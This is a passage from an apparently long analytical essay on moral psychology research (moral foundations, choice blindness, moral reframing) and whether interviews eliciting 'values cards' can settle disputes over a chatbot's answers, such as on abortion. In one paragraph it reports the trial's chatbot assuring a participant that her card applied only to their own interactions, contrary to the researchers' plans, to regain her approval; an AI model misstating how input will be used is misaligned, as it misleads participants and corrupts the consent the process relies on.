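Someone who knew only that one stranger was liberal and another conservative could guess which of them scored higher on authority and be right about seven times in ten. A guess about care would be little better than chance. These differences are worth knowing about, but the two groups' values overlap considerably.

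The figures may overstate or understate the gap between liberals and conservatives. Castilla-Estévez included one large set of YourMorals data, which probably exaggerates the gap. But six short questions are a noisy measure of how much someone cares about authority, and noise makes correlations look weaker than they are. According to Castilla-Estévez, Kivikangas and colleagues also found larger gaps in the United States and New Zealand than in the European countries they could compare, so an American company relying on the table would slightly underestimate how much its customers' values differ.

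The average differences between liberals and conservatives also don't hold for every group. Young reports that conservative women valued care about as much as liberal women did, so conservative men accounted for the difference in care. Among Black Americans, the link between conservatism and authority or purity was very weak. Kivikangas adds that Black and Hispanic Americans with little interest in politics showed no difference between liberals and conservatives on any foundation. The binding foundations are also linked more to conservatism on social issues than on economic ones, which makes disputes about abortion harder to settle.

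This matters for deciding whose agreement would end a dispute over a chatbot. The 2023 trial recruited ordinary participants from an online panel, and many of them may have had little stake in the argument. The people who write to a company about its chatbot, organize boycotts or brief a senator are likely to be closer to the YourMorals volunteers. A rule that satisfied the first group could still face loud opposition from the second. (Each side also tends to imagine that the other is more extreme than it is, as Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) found with 2,212 Americans.)

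### Weighing one value against another

The questionnaire measures only indirectly how people weigh values against each other, because they rate each item separately. If someone gives top marks to both "It is important to respect everyone's rights" and "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn," a researcher would have to make her choose between them to find out which she would give up when a daughter disobeys her parents.

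PsyPost's *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives* describes research in Portugal on moral priorities. The research suggests that liberals and conservatives differ in how they rank their values when those values conflict, as well as in which values they hold. This finding may not apply to Americans, but it fits the idea that opponents can hold the same values but rank them differently.

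Liberals and conservatives look more alike when they judge specific acts. The Moral Foundations Vignettes are short scenarios that describe particular wrongs and avoid openly political content. Except for purity, people's politics predict their judgments of these wrongs less well than they predict scores on the questionnaire. When British and American respondents choose which of two specific wrongs is worse, even people at opposite ends of the political spectrum rank the wrongs in much the same order. Their rankings agree much less when they choose between the questionnaire's abstract statements.

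One explanation is that people answer abstract questions partly by describing the kind of person they think they are. A liberal may hesitate to say that authority matters but still be shocked when a pupil spits at a teacher. This would support the approach of the Meaning Alignment Institute, whose interview also moves people from general statements to choices they have made. But people agree more easily about specific wrongs when researchers have deliberately left out the contested ones. Agreement that it is wrong to mock a disabled child is little evidence of agreement on abortion.

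Democrats and Republicans may also disagree on a reply even if the weights they give to values broadly overlap, as the earlier arithmetic about the girl's question showed. A modest average difference between the parties could put most Democrats on one side and most Republicans on the other if many people's weights are near the point where the preferred reply switches, while a larger difference might hardly matter if few people's weights are near it. The foundation scores cannot show which is the case, because researchers measured them without reference to any particular decision.

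### When fairness means two things

Even an accurate measure of how much weight people give a value would mislead if liberals and conservatives had different criteria for what counts as that value. Fairness is the clearest example. One item in the original questionnaire asks whether it is morally wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. Someone who believes fairness means keeping what your family has earned will disagree, and the questionnaire will count him as caring less about fairness, though he might care about it a great deal. Some of the gap in fairness scores therefore comes from measuring everyone by one side's idea of fairness.

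In 2023, Haidt, Graham and several colleagues released a revised questionnaire, developed with 25 populations answering in their own languages, that replaces the single fairness scale with two. Equality concerns people being treated alike and ending up with similar shares, and proportionality concerns people getting what their effort or contribution deserves. This is an improvement, partly because it separates two values that everyone can endorse under the name of fairness. A chatbot told to "be fair" would have to pick one, or explain both, when a user asked about taxes.

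Other items may have similar problems that are harder to see. Castilla-Estévez notes that critics have found limits to measurement invariance across race and religion. A questionnaire is invariant if people who care equally about something give the same answers about it, whatever group they belong to. The purity items may not meet this standard. Some concern chastity and whether God would approve, so a devout churchgoer could score higher than an atheist who thinks pornography degrades people, even if both felt the same disgust at the same things. Low purity scores among liberals would then partly reflect their lower church attendance.

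The form of the question also affects answers. In *Measuring Morality*, Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023) analyzed the responses of 464,229 people in five samples. Their statistical model fitted the answers much better when it accounted for whether an item asked people to rate the relevance of a concern or their agreement with a statement. Two people with the same concerns can therefore get somewhat different scores because one tends to give higher relevance ratings.

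Liberals and conservatives still differ, but the scores combine how much people care about a value with what they think the word covers, and the two are hard to separate afterward. This makes apparent agreement as doubtful as apparent disagreement. The gap on fairness exaggerates the difference in how much the two sides care about fairness, and the high overlap on care could hide different ideas of what caring for a frightened girl requires.

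### Whose authority

The item "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn" doesn't name an authority. If most people picture a police officer or a priest, a conservative may rate the item highly because she likes those authorities, and she might feel differently about a union leader or a diversity officer. Voelkel and Brandt describe research by Frimer and colleagues, who found that people asked to name authorities listed mostly those associated with conservative politics. When the authorities were explicitly liberal, liberals endorsed obedience more than conservatives did.

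Voelkel and Brandt (2019), in *The effect of ideological identification on the endorsement of moral values depends...*, extended this to all five foundations in two experiments with 958 Americans from an online marketplace for paid tasks. They published their predictions and analysis plan in advance and tested two extreme hypotheses. If liberals and conservatives simply hold different values, the gap between them should be the same whichever group a question is about. If the values merely express group loyalty, the gap should disappear when a question is about a politically neutral group and reverse when it is about the other side's people.

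In the first experiment, 542 people each answered one of four versions of the questionnaire. One kept the original wording. Each of the others added one group to every item, so that "Justice is the most important requirement for a society" became a statement about justice for liberals, conservatives or middle-class people. The middle class served as the neutral group because earlier respondents had rated it the most politically moderate. The table shows how much the average score changed with each step toward the conservative end of a seven-point scale. An asterisk marks changes too small to distinguish from zero.

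| Foundation | Original wording | Middle-class people | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.26 | −0.10 |
| Authority | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.32 | −0.06* |
| Purity | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.05* |
| Fairness | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.04* | −0.23 |

The table omits care because the group an item named made no detectable difference to it. Liberals scored slightly higher on care regardless of the group, by 0.06 per step.

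The gap between liberals and conservatives seems to come partly from a real difference in values and partly from which group the items are about. Conservatives cared more about loyalty, authority and purity when the items were about the middle class. When the items named liberals, the conservative lead on authority and purity disappeared, and liberals cared more about loyalty. Liberals also cared more than conservatives about fairness toward liberals, but had no clear lead on fairness toward conservatives.

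Some of the reworded items were odd, because agreeing that justice for conservatives matters is partly a way of saying that you like conservatives. So Voelkel and Brandt ran a second experiment with 416 people and more natural vignettes. In one, a student calls her professor a fool during class, and the professor is a liberal, a conservative, or someone with no stated politics. Participants rated how wrong each act was on a five-point scale. Conservatives condemned disrespect more than liberals did when the authority was conservative or had no stated politics, but there was no reliable difference when the authority was liberal. The difference on loyalty also disappeared when the vignettes named liberals. On purity, conservatives still condemned violations more than liberals did in that case, but by a smaller margin.

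This time, judgments about care also depended on political context. With no politics mentioned, the two sides condemned hurtful acts equally. When the vignettes involved conservatives, conservatives condemned the acts more, and when they involved liberals, liberals did. The acts were emotionally hurtful, so the result may not extend to physical harm, let alone to whether a fetus can be harmed.

Voelkel and Brandt conclude that people have both moral values and group interests, and adjust what they say about one to suit the other. In the chatbot dispute, the sides differ in how much weight they give a value and in which cases they apply it to, and the second difference depends partly on who is affected. Two people may both want the chatbot to respect authority and then disagree when a 16-year-old asks whether she has to obey her father, her pastor or the school nurse. Both could support a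 values card that says "respect the authorities in the user's life" until the chatbot had to choose which authority to respect.

### Whose harm

A rival account suggests that liberals and conservatives may differ almost entirely in whom or what they apply their values to. Voelkel and Brandt note that Gray, Young and Waytz argued in 2012 that morality rests on a single value, harm. Kurt Gray and his colleagues have since applied the idea to political disagreement. In their view, liberals and conservatives both judge an act by whether it seems to hurt someone vulnerable, and they disagree because they see different people or things as vulnerable.

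The abortion debate fits this account better than it fits the five foundations. Opponents say that abortion kills a child, and rarely that it is disloyal or disrespectful. Supporters of abortion rights talk about what happens to girls and women who cannot get one. Both sides are talking about harm, and each thinks the other has overlooked the person in most danger. Arguments over immigration can be similar, with one side worried about the family at the border and the other about the victim of a crime.

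Purity is harder to explain as a concern about harm. One item in the foundations questionnaire says that people should not do disgusting things "even if no one is harmed", and a foundations theorist can point out that many people agree with it. Someone who takes Gray's side can reply that people don't necessarily believe nobody is harmed just because they are told so. For example, someone asked about a brother and sister who secretly sleep together may still suspect that it will damage one of them. The foundations theorist has a good answer to this. If harm can include damage to a soul, a nation's honor or the natural order, it is hard to name a wrong that would count against Gray's theory, and liberals and conservatives who both "care about harm" may agree only on the word.

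Voelkel and Brandt's results are a problem for both accounts. Conservatives still valued authority and loyalty toward middle-class people more than liberals did, which is hard to explain if people care only about harm, unless conservatives also think disrespect does more damage than liberals think it does. Fixed weights on each side wouldn't easily explain why responses shifted when the group changed. The experiments don't test Gray's account directly, though, because they varied political allegiance and his account concerns perceived vulnerability. A conservative might think a liberal professor can be hurt and still not mind much. Voelkel and Brandt also suggest that loyalty to one's own side may have a special role among moral values, though they don't argue that it explains everything.

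How to look for a common rule for the chatbot depends on which account is right. A compromise like reply D in the earlier example might settle a dispute about how to weigh values, but not one about who can be harmed. One of the questionnaire's care items is "It can never be right to kill a human being." A volunteer at a pregnancy support center and a volunteer who drives patients to an abortion clinic could both agree strongly with it and get the same care score, yet want the chatbot to give the girl opposite advice.

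## Whether values lead to positions or follow from them

Suppose two men both want the chatbot to advise the girl against an abortion, and both tell the interviewer they care about protecting life. The first has felt that way since childhood and opposes abortion because of it. The second joined a political party over taxes, picked up its view of abortion from friends he made there, and began talking about protecting life when someone asked him to explain his position. Neither is lying, and both would approve the same values card. But the first man would probably change his position if he became convinced that an early fetus isn't a life in the sense he cares about, while the second would probably change his when his party did.

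Here, a value lies behind a position if changing the value, or the person's view of what it covers, would change the position. Klingefjord and colleagues treat this as the normal case. Their example is someone who believes flat organizations are right and hierarchies wrong. He may believe this because he values hearing out people without power, or because he values efficiency and thinks large hierarchies waste effort. His opinion alone doesn't reveal which, so an interviewer has to ask. Asking him makes sense if the value came first and he can still identify it.

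### Reasons that come afterward

Much of moral psychology suggests that he often can't. *The emotional dog and its rational tail* (Haidt, 2001) sets out the social intuitionist model, in which moral judgments generally come from quick, automatic reactions and people usually construct their moral reasoning after they have judged. The model is "social" because it gives other people and the surrounding culture a larger role than private reflection. Someone who hears the girl's question feels at once that an abortion would be wrong, or that nobody should pressure her, and then looks for reasons that fit if an interviewer asks why.

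A quick reaction can still express a value. A person who flinches when a father mocks his daughter presumably cares about kindness, whether or not she can explain the flinch. So the model allows that values shape positions, but it gives reason to doubt people's reports of those values. Graham, Nosek and colleagues conceded something similar when they built the moral foundations questionnaire. In a passage that Haidt quotes in *Are moral foundations heritable?*, they call people's ratings of what is relevant to their moral judgments "self-theories", which may not match how those people actually judge. The trial's chatbot also asked for a self-theory when it asked participants what they pay attention to when they choose.

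Sometimes people run out of reasons for a moral judgment but keep it anyway, which Haidt calls being morally dumbfounded. In Haidt's summary of a 2001 study with Matthew Hersh, conservatives moralized sexual issues more than liberals did and were more likely to be dumbfounded. The differences were largest on homosexuality, which was politically contested at the time, and much smaller on consensual incest. This fits the idea that people pick up some judgments from their side in a political conflict, though it would also fit a strong personal reaction that is hard to put into words.

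In *Justifying attitudes by appealing to values* (1988), the psychologists Connie Kristiansen and Mark Zanna found that people who disagreed about abortion, or about allowing nuclear weapons into Canada, also disagreed about which values were relevant to the issue. They suggested that people appeal to values partly to defend attitudes they already have. A one-time survey can't establish this, because the same pattern would appear if people had reasoned from different values to different attitudes. To find out which came first, researchers have to question the same people more than once.

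### Questioning the same people twice

In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017), Smith, Alford and colleagues tested whether moral foundations underlie politics by surveying Australian twins around 2008 and again around 2010. They reasoned that, if so, a person's foundations should be fairly stable, changes in them should predict changes in political attitudes, and they should be partly heritable. On a heritable trait, identical twins should resemble each other more than fraternal twins do. Instead, people's foundation scores varied substantially between the surveys, these changes explained little of the change in their politics, and there was little sign of heritability.

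Haidt, who had reviewed an earlier version of the study for another journal, objected to how the researchers measured the foundations. The first survey had only two questions for each foundation, compared with 23 for political attitudes. He checked the same questions in data from 28,596 people and found that their average reliability, roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences, was 0.53, compared with 0.74 for the full questionnaire. Smith and colleagues had defended their short scales by showing that each correlated at 0.73 to 0.88 with a longer scale that contained the same two questions. Haidt got a correlation of 0.74 by doing the same with columns of random digits. He compared the study to tracking two mountains over time by photographing one and having his eight-year-old son draw the other, which would make the second mountain seem to change a lot.

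Noisy measurement can also give a false impression of whether politics drives moral foundations or the reverse. In this invented example, nobody's politics or foundations change between two surveys and neither influences the other, but people's true scores on the two correlate at 0.6. The political measure has a reliability of 0.9, and the foundation measures have the reliabilities Haidt found. A researcher predicts each later score from both earlier ones. The last two columns show the weight, in standard deviations, that each prediction gives to the earlier score on the other measure.

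| Questions per foundation | Reliability | Weight of earlier politics in predicting later foundations | Weight of earlier foundations in predicting later politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Politics can seem to shape morals far more than morals shape politics, even when neither affects the other. A noisy authority score captures only part of how much someone cares about authority. Because her politics are correlated with her view of authority, her political score supplies some of the missing information. Better questions reduce this illusion but don't remove it. Even with six questions per moral foundation, politics looks 2.6 times as influential as morals.

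Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019), in *Ideology Justifies Morality*, used three data sets from two countries to test the objection that poor measurement explained the earlier results, and found no support for it. Political attitudes were again stable over time, and there was "some evidence" that they predicted moral foundations better than foundations predicted them. According to Penn State's news report, political ideology was two or three times better at predicting foundations, while foundations did not predict ideology. Hatemi adds in that report that prediction doesn't prove causation.

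In the invented example, noise alone produces a ratio of about two or three, so a ratio that size is not strong evidence by itself. The case depends on how fully Hatemi and colleagues ruled out noise. Still, the studies give reason to doubt that a person's foundation scores are a fixed base from which her politics follow.

In his reply to the twin study, Haidt too gives a more complicated account, writing that ideology is a social identity and "not just a direct readout" of someone's moral foundations scores. A person who becomes more compassionate after traveling in a poor country need not change parties, and people can change their politics while their foundations stay the same, as owners can remodel a house without changing its foundation. This makes his theory compatible with the panel results, but less useful for settling political disputes. If people with the same moral foundations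 can have very different politics, we learn little about whether two people will agree by finding that they share those foundations.

The best evidence that people don't simply copy their party's positions concerns abortion. In *Changing Sides or Changing Minds?*, Thomas Carsey and Geoffrey Layman (2006) used surveys that questioned the same Americans in 1992, 1994 and 1996. Among people who knew where the parties stood on an issue, those who considered it important tended to move toward the party that agreed with them, while those who considered it unimportant tended to adopt their party's view. People who knew of no difference between the parties did neither. The pattern held for abortion, government services and help for Black Americans.

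Both kinds of person described at the start of this section probably exist, and the first is more common among people who care about the issue. That supports the premise, because these people are the most likely to fight over the chatbot's reply. But Carsey and Layman studied positions and parties, and a strong position might rest on a value, a gut reaction or a church's teaching. Their evidence makes it less likely that committed people take their positions from their party, but it doesn't show that those positions come from values, or that a 15-minute interview could find those values.

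### Defending an answer one never gave

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested how well people know their own moral views by secretly changing the views they had recorded on paper. They asked 160 people walking through a park to fill in a short survey on a clipboard. Half rated their agreement with general moral principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. The others rated statements about concrete issues in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. Both groups used a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree).

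The first page had a slip of paper lightly glued over some of the statements. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue there and came off, exposing the opposite statements underneath. A participant who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail now saw the same rating next to a statement that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked her to read aloud and explain three of her answers, two of which had been reversed.

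Participants caught 41% of the reversals immediately, usually assuming that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Even when the researchers included everyone who said later that something had felt wrong, more than half of the reversals went unnoticed. Most participants (69%) missed at least one, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. The results were similar for general principles and concrete issues.

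People with stronger opinions noticed more of the reversals, but they still missed 31% of those made to answers at the extreme ends of the scale. Participants who said they had strong moral convictions in general were no more likely to notice, while politically active people were better at catching reversals on the concrete issues. Three raters who didn't know the original answers judged what position each explanation supported. Their judgments correlated with the reversed ratings (0.71) at least as strongly as with the genuine ratings for unaltered answers (0.59), so a listener could not have told from the explanations which views people had originally expressed.

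Hall and colleagues note that this result is also awkward for gut-feeling theories, because if people had reliable moral reactions to these issues, defending the opposite of their own answer should have felt wrong. Some participants may have had no settled view. However, the researchers chose issues that the Swedish public was then debating, and the answers people failed to defend were on average 4.4 points from their reversals on a nine-point scale.

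Experimenters first found this effect, known as choice blindness, in judgments of attractiveness. They asked people which of two faces was more attractive, used a card trick to hand them the other one, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants missed 87% of the switches at the time, according to the summary in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some justified their choice with features that only the rejected face had. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that researchers have replicated choice blindness in various domains, and that people sometimes come to like the switched option more.

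Two later studies on politics had somewhat different results. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) reversed some of the answers that 140 people had given on political issues. Participants corrected only about half of the reversals. Their attitudes shifted toward the false answers, and the shift was still present a week later. It was considerably larger among people asked to give arguments. A second experiment with 232 people had the same result. But in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, which Rieznik and colleagues (2017) conducted in Argentina, reversing answers did not change how people intended to vote. Participants were also less confident in the reversed answers even when they hadn't noticed the change, which suggests that some trace of their original view remained.

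### What approval of a card shows

Nearly nine in ten participants in the 2023 trial felt well represented by the process. The park experiment shows why this is weak proof that the cards state the values behind their positions. If people will defend the opposite of an answer they gave minutes earlier, they will probably also approve a reasonable paragraph about themselves, especially one that an attentive chatbot has drafted from their own words. (People also tend to accept vague descriptions of themselves, which is a separate problem.)

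The trial's handling of similar cards adds to the doubt. A participant whose card closely matched an existing one saw the existing card instead of her own, and 95% of participants said later that the substitute represented them well. Klingefjord and colleagues set strict rules for a match, so most substitutes were probably close. But the figure would look much the same if people readily accepted whatever card they saw. A better test would change one important line of some cards, or give some participants a card that conflicts with what they said, and count how many object. This variation on the clipboard trick would have been easy to run in an online study.

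Someone defending the trial could answer that its chatbot asked people about choices they had made, not to justify a position, and that a person who has never lived by a value would struggle to describe what she attends to when acting on it. Klingefjord and colleagues make roughly this argument when they claim that their cards are harder to fabricate than slogans. The argument has some merit, because remembering how you chose a school for your child is different from defending a number on a clipboard.

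The chatbot didn't always ask about the past, though. It was meant to ask for personal stories when people couldn't answer its other questions, and one of those, about the good thing a rule was meant to protect, is a request for a justification. Memories can also change. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 volunteers watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it. The researchers secretly altered some of the answers and asked the volunteers to explain the altered versions. Most volunteers missed the changes, and most of those who missed them later remembered the film in line with the altered answers.

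The paper's one full interview shows how far a true story can be from the position it is supposed to explain. The interview is with the woman who began by saying that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that the girl would be committing murder. When the chatbot asked about a decision in which her faith had guided her, she described a time in college when she thought she was pregnant. She said she would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself, but that she had since matured in her faith and changed her mind about being pro-choice.

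Her story is some evidence for the premise, since by her own account a deeper faith came with a new position on abortion. But the choice she described went against the value the interview was meant to find, and the resulting card, "Religious Adherence", is an instruction for ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. It doesn't mention the baby, its pain or its soul. She approved the card on condition that the user was a Christian, and withdrew her approval when the chatbot said it would respect other users' faiths too. The chatbot then assured her the card concerned only its interactions with her, which wasn't how the researchers planned to use it, and she agreed again, "but only with fellow Christians". Klingefjord and colleagues present the interview as a success. Faith clearly matters to her, but if she kept her faith and stopped believing that a fetus has a soul, her position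 might well change, and the card would stay the same.

Past choices are evidence that a card states something the person really cares about, but not that this value produced her position. This is the main weakness of the defense based on past choices. A man may have learned patience by nursing his mother through a long illness, describe exactly what he attended to at her bedside, and still have taken his view of abortion from his party. His card would be true, but agreement on it would not change his view of abortion.

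A bolder reply accepts all this but holds that the order doesn't matter. The aim is a rule for the chatbot that both sides can accept, and people can agree on a value whether the value or the position came first. Signatories can likewise agree to a treaty's principles whether they adopted them before or after choosing a side. Strandberg and colleagues' results also suggest that reasons people make up on the spot can become views they hold a week later, so an interview might give participants a shared value they didn't have before.

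The reply gives no reason to expect positions to move closer, because a position that came from a party or a gut reaction doesn't depend on the value a person later attached to it. If that value starts to favor an answer the person dislikes, they can find another value. The reply is more persuasive about a common rule, since people can accept a rule for different reasons. But the second man from the start of this section would accept the rule only until his party opposed it. An agreement with him would last longer if his party were part of it.

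The reply also removes much of the original claim's appeal. The Meaning Alignment Institute says opponents already share the values behind their views, so an interviewer only has to uncover them. If the interview helps create those values, whoever writes the chatbot's questions influences what people agree on. Each side would then want to see the questions, and might reasonably ask to write some of them.

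## Whether arguing from the other side's values changes minds

People explain their positions so readily that asking for their reasons reveals little about what the positions depend on. In persuasion experiments, researchers instead argue that a position one side dislikes serves something that side cares about, then check whether support for the position rises.

Arguing for a position from the other side's values is called moral reframing. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, the researchers most associated with it, tested two short articles in favor of same-sex marriage. One made the usual liberal argument that all citizens deserve equal treatment. The other, aimed at conservatives, who on average score higher on loyalty than liberals, described same-sex couples as proud and patriotic Americans.

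### What a success or a failure would mean

Moral reframing assumes that the two sides care about different things. If liberals and conservatives gave fairness and loyalty the same weight, there would be no reason to write a second article for conservatives. A conservative who finds that article convincing adopts the liberal's position for a reason the liberal may not care about. This brings their positions closer without bringing their values closer, so a successful experiment can't show that opponents share values.

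When an argument from the other side's values fails to persuade, the failure doesn't settle whether the two sides' values differ. The article making the argument may be dull, or the reader may have taken her position from her party and not care much how it relates to loyalty. An argument from loyalty or purity may also fail with conservatives because they care most about the same thing as liberals.

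The experiments do test the first of the five premises, that values lie behind positions. The loyalty article is meant to change what the reader thinks loyalty covers. It describes loyal Americans whom she may have seen as outsiders. If her support for same-sex marriage then rises, loyalty had some influence on her position. Feinberg and Willer conclude from their results that values do influence positions, contrary to critics who think people use values only to justify positions they already hold. They add that positions probably influence values too.

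Even if arguing from the other side's values clearly changed minds, it wouldn't prove that those values produced the original positions, because a value can influence a position it didn't produce. A man who opposes same-sex marriage because his party does might still soften out of respect for military service when he learns that the married women next door both served in the army.

### The first experiments

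In 2013 Feinberg and Willer tested two messages about the environment. One was about care and urged people to "start caring about the environment". The other was about purity and included the line "We should regard the pollution of the places we live in to be disgusting" (both quoted in Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023, *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism?*). A third group read about the history of neckties (*Replication of The moral roots of environmental attitudes by Feinberg and Willer*). The purity message did more than the care message to raise conservatives' concern for the environment, support for environmental laws and belief in global warming. It brought their environmental attitudes level with those of liberals.

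Wolsko, Ariceaga and Seiden (2016), in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, tested a message that appealed to loyalty, authority and purity together, telling readers to "take pride in the American tradition of performing one's civic duty". Compared with a message about reducing harm, it narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives in climate attitudes, intentions to conserve and donations to protect the environment.

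In 2015, Feinberg and Willer applied the technique to issues beyond the environment in four persuasion experiments. Each participant read one article. The table gives the shifts in support on a five-point scale for only the side that the article was meant to persuade. The asterisk marks a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| Position and audience | People | Argument from the audience's values | Shift compared with the other side's usual argument | Shift compared with an unrelated article |
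|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal health care, to conservatives | 258 | Purity: uninsured people mean more infection and disease | 0.38 for the Affordable Care Act, 0.26* for universal health care | not tested |
| High military spending, to liberals | 306 | Fairness: the military helps disadvantaged people to overcome poverty | 0.52 | not tested |
| Same-sex marriage, to conservatives | 261 | Loyalty: same-sex couples are patriotic Americans | 0.58 | 0.52 |
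| English as the official language, to liberals | 278 | Fairness: immigrants who learn English face less discrimination | not tested | 0.42 |

The last column matters most because an article can beat a rival that annoys readers without persuading anyone itself. In the marriage experiment, conservatives who read the usual equality argument were no more or less supportive than those who read about the history of skiing, so the loyalty article's advantage didn't come from the equality article putting them off. The published coefficients imply that the gap in support between people one standard deviation to the left and right of the average was about 1.3 points after the skiing article and 0.6 after the loyalty article. Most of this narrowing came from higher support among conservatives. The rest came from slightly lower support among liberals, which could be due to chance.

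In the military experiment, liberals who had read the fairness article agreed more that the military reduces inequality, and this belief statistically accounted for part of their greater support for military spending. Reframing is supposed to work this way, but someone who simply liked the article might have given higher answers to both questions.

The conservatives in these experiments were not very conservative. Feinberg and Willer estimated the effect for a person one standard deviation to the right of their sample's average, and their volunteers leaned left. On a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative, that person scored about 4.7 in the health care experiment and 4.9 in the marriage experiment. People who campaign against a chatbot's answers on abortion are probably much further to the right.

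In *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, Voelkel and Feinberg (2018) tried to turn people against their own presidential candidate about ten weeks before the 2016 election. They showed 397 Americans a message against Donald Trump. Conservatives who read that he had been disloyal to the country rated their likelihood of voting for him at 56 out of 100, compared with 75 among those who read that he treated Muslims unfairly. In a second experiment with 392 people, liberals rated their likelihood of voting for Hillary Clinton at 63 after a fairness message about her paid speeches to Wall Street banks, and at 76 after a loyalty message that mentioned the attack on Americans in Benghazi.

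Differences of 19 and 13 points would be enormous in a real campaign, but the evidence for them is weak. The first experiment had only 85 conservatives, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 32 points. In the second, the test of whether the messages affected liberals differently from everyone else was not statistically significant. Neither experiment had a group that read nothing political, as Voelkel and Feinberg acknowledge.

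The messages also made different accusations. Conservatives read either that Trump had avoided the Vietnam draft to join his father's business or that his statements encouraged prejudice. A conservative who cared equally about loyalty and fairness might still be more troubled by the first, because he believed it and doubted the second. Most of the 2015 articles have the same problem. For example, the claim that the uninsured spread disease gives readers a new reason as well as appealing to a different value.

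### Strengthening the views people already hold

Day and colleagues (2014) studied how moral language affects people who already agree with an argument. For each of five issues (immigration, the environment, economic markets, social programs and education), they expressed a position in terms of each of the five moral foundations. One of the loyalty versions was "Economic freedom is a cornerstone of what it means to be American." Participants wrote two or three points in support of each statement they saw and then answered questions about the issues. A comparison group answered the questions first.

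The 569 people in the first study saw conservative positions. Conservatives became more conservative after seeing versions that appealed to authority or purity, by 0.39 and 0.26 standard deviations respectively. Liberals did not move toward the conservative positions, even when the statements appealed to care or fairness. The 558 people in the second study saw liberal positions, and liberals became more liberal after seeing the care and fairness versions. There was also some persuasion across the divide, as versions based on loyalty, authority or purity moved participants about a quarter of a standard deviation toward the liberal position, with no clear difference between liberals and conservatives.

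The writing task could explain part of these results, because people who have just written arguments for a position may see it more favorably. It can't explain all of them, because conservatives in the second study wrote just as many points supporting the care and fairness versions, which didn't change their views.

Day and colleagues conclude that the evidence for entrenchment, in which people's existing views grow stronger, was more consistent than the evidence for persuasion. This weakens the case for trying to end a dispute by getting people to talk about values. Telling a committed opponent of abortion that her position expresses respect for life, or a committed supporter that his expresses compassion, could leave the two further apart. The chatbot in the 2023 trial might have avoided this by steering people toward their past choices, but the researchers did not report measuring whether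 positions changed.

### Later and larger tests

Kim and colleagues tested the three conservative foundations one at a time, following a preregistered plan. Their messages were a few sentences long and asked people to protect the environment out of loyalty to the country, respect for authority or a wish to keep nature pure. In a pilot study, 64% to 70% of readers correctly identified the value in each message. In the main study, 705 American adults read one of the three messages or a plain version, then rated how likely they were to do things like recycle, compost or turn off lights.

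Conservatives reported weaker intentions than liberals whichever message they read. With the plain message, intentions fell by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale for each step toward the conservative end of the political scale, so a message that erased the divide would have raised this slope by 0.15. The estimated changes were 0.03 for loyalty (upper confidence limit 0.14), −0.06 for authority (0.05) and −0.03 for purity (0.08). These results count against the idea that any of the messages erased the divide, but they do not quite rule out that the loyalty or purity message halved it. Only about 215 participants were conservatives, or roughly 54 for each message, and adding a phrase about loyalty to a request to recycle is a weak form of reframing compared with a 300-word article.

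Weak messages can't be the whole explanation. Voit, Twardawski and Fischer (2026), in *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism*, ran a preregistered replication of work by Wolsko and colleagues. In both of its studies, appeals to conservative values failed to bridge the divide on environmental attitudes or intentions. Kim and colleagues also mention an unpublished 2018 attempt by Crawford to replicate one of the Wolsko experiments, which failed too.

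*Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025) reports a test on 699 Turkish speakers in which a message about sanctity made conservatives more supportive of protecting the environment, while a message about care had no significant effect on attitudes. Both messages increased donations. The sanctity message worked mainly on people with low or moderate scores for actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own beliefs. The message may appeal to people who don't examine it closely, which would make it a poor basis for an agreement that has to survive argument.

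The largest test covers climate messages in general, so it bears on moral reframing indirectly. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, compared the ten most-cited strategies in one experiment with 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none of the ten increased donations. The effects varied little between the parties, contrary to theories, such as moral reframing, that predict a tailored message will work mainly on its target group. Feinberg, Willer and Wolsko are all coauthors, so this disappointing result did not come from opponents of the approach.

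The shifts in the 2015 experiments look much larger than this. Stretched onto a 100-point scale, they would run from about 7 to 15 points. Sample size probably explains some of the difference. In the comparison between the loyalty article and the skiing article, the margin of error was such that only a difference of about 12 points out of 100 or more could count as significant. If the true effect had been 4 points, an experiment of that size would have detected it about one time in ten, and on those occasions would have made it look at least three times as large as it was. Journals tend to publish the occasions when something turns up. (The comparison is rough, because the climate figures cover everybody and the 2015 figures only the target audience.)

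Moral reframing has also worked on some issues other than the environment. *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing* (Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla, 2024) cites a study by Kaplan and colleagues (2023) in which reframed videos about wearing masks weakened conservatives' objections for at least a week, but it also lists several other studies in which reframing failed. Reframing seems to sometimes shift people's views a little, on some issues, when the message is good. This modestly supports the premise that values influence positions, but it gives little reason to expect two sides to come to agree on what a chatbot should tell a pregnant girl.

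### Reluctance to use the other side's language

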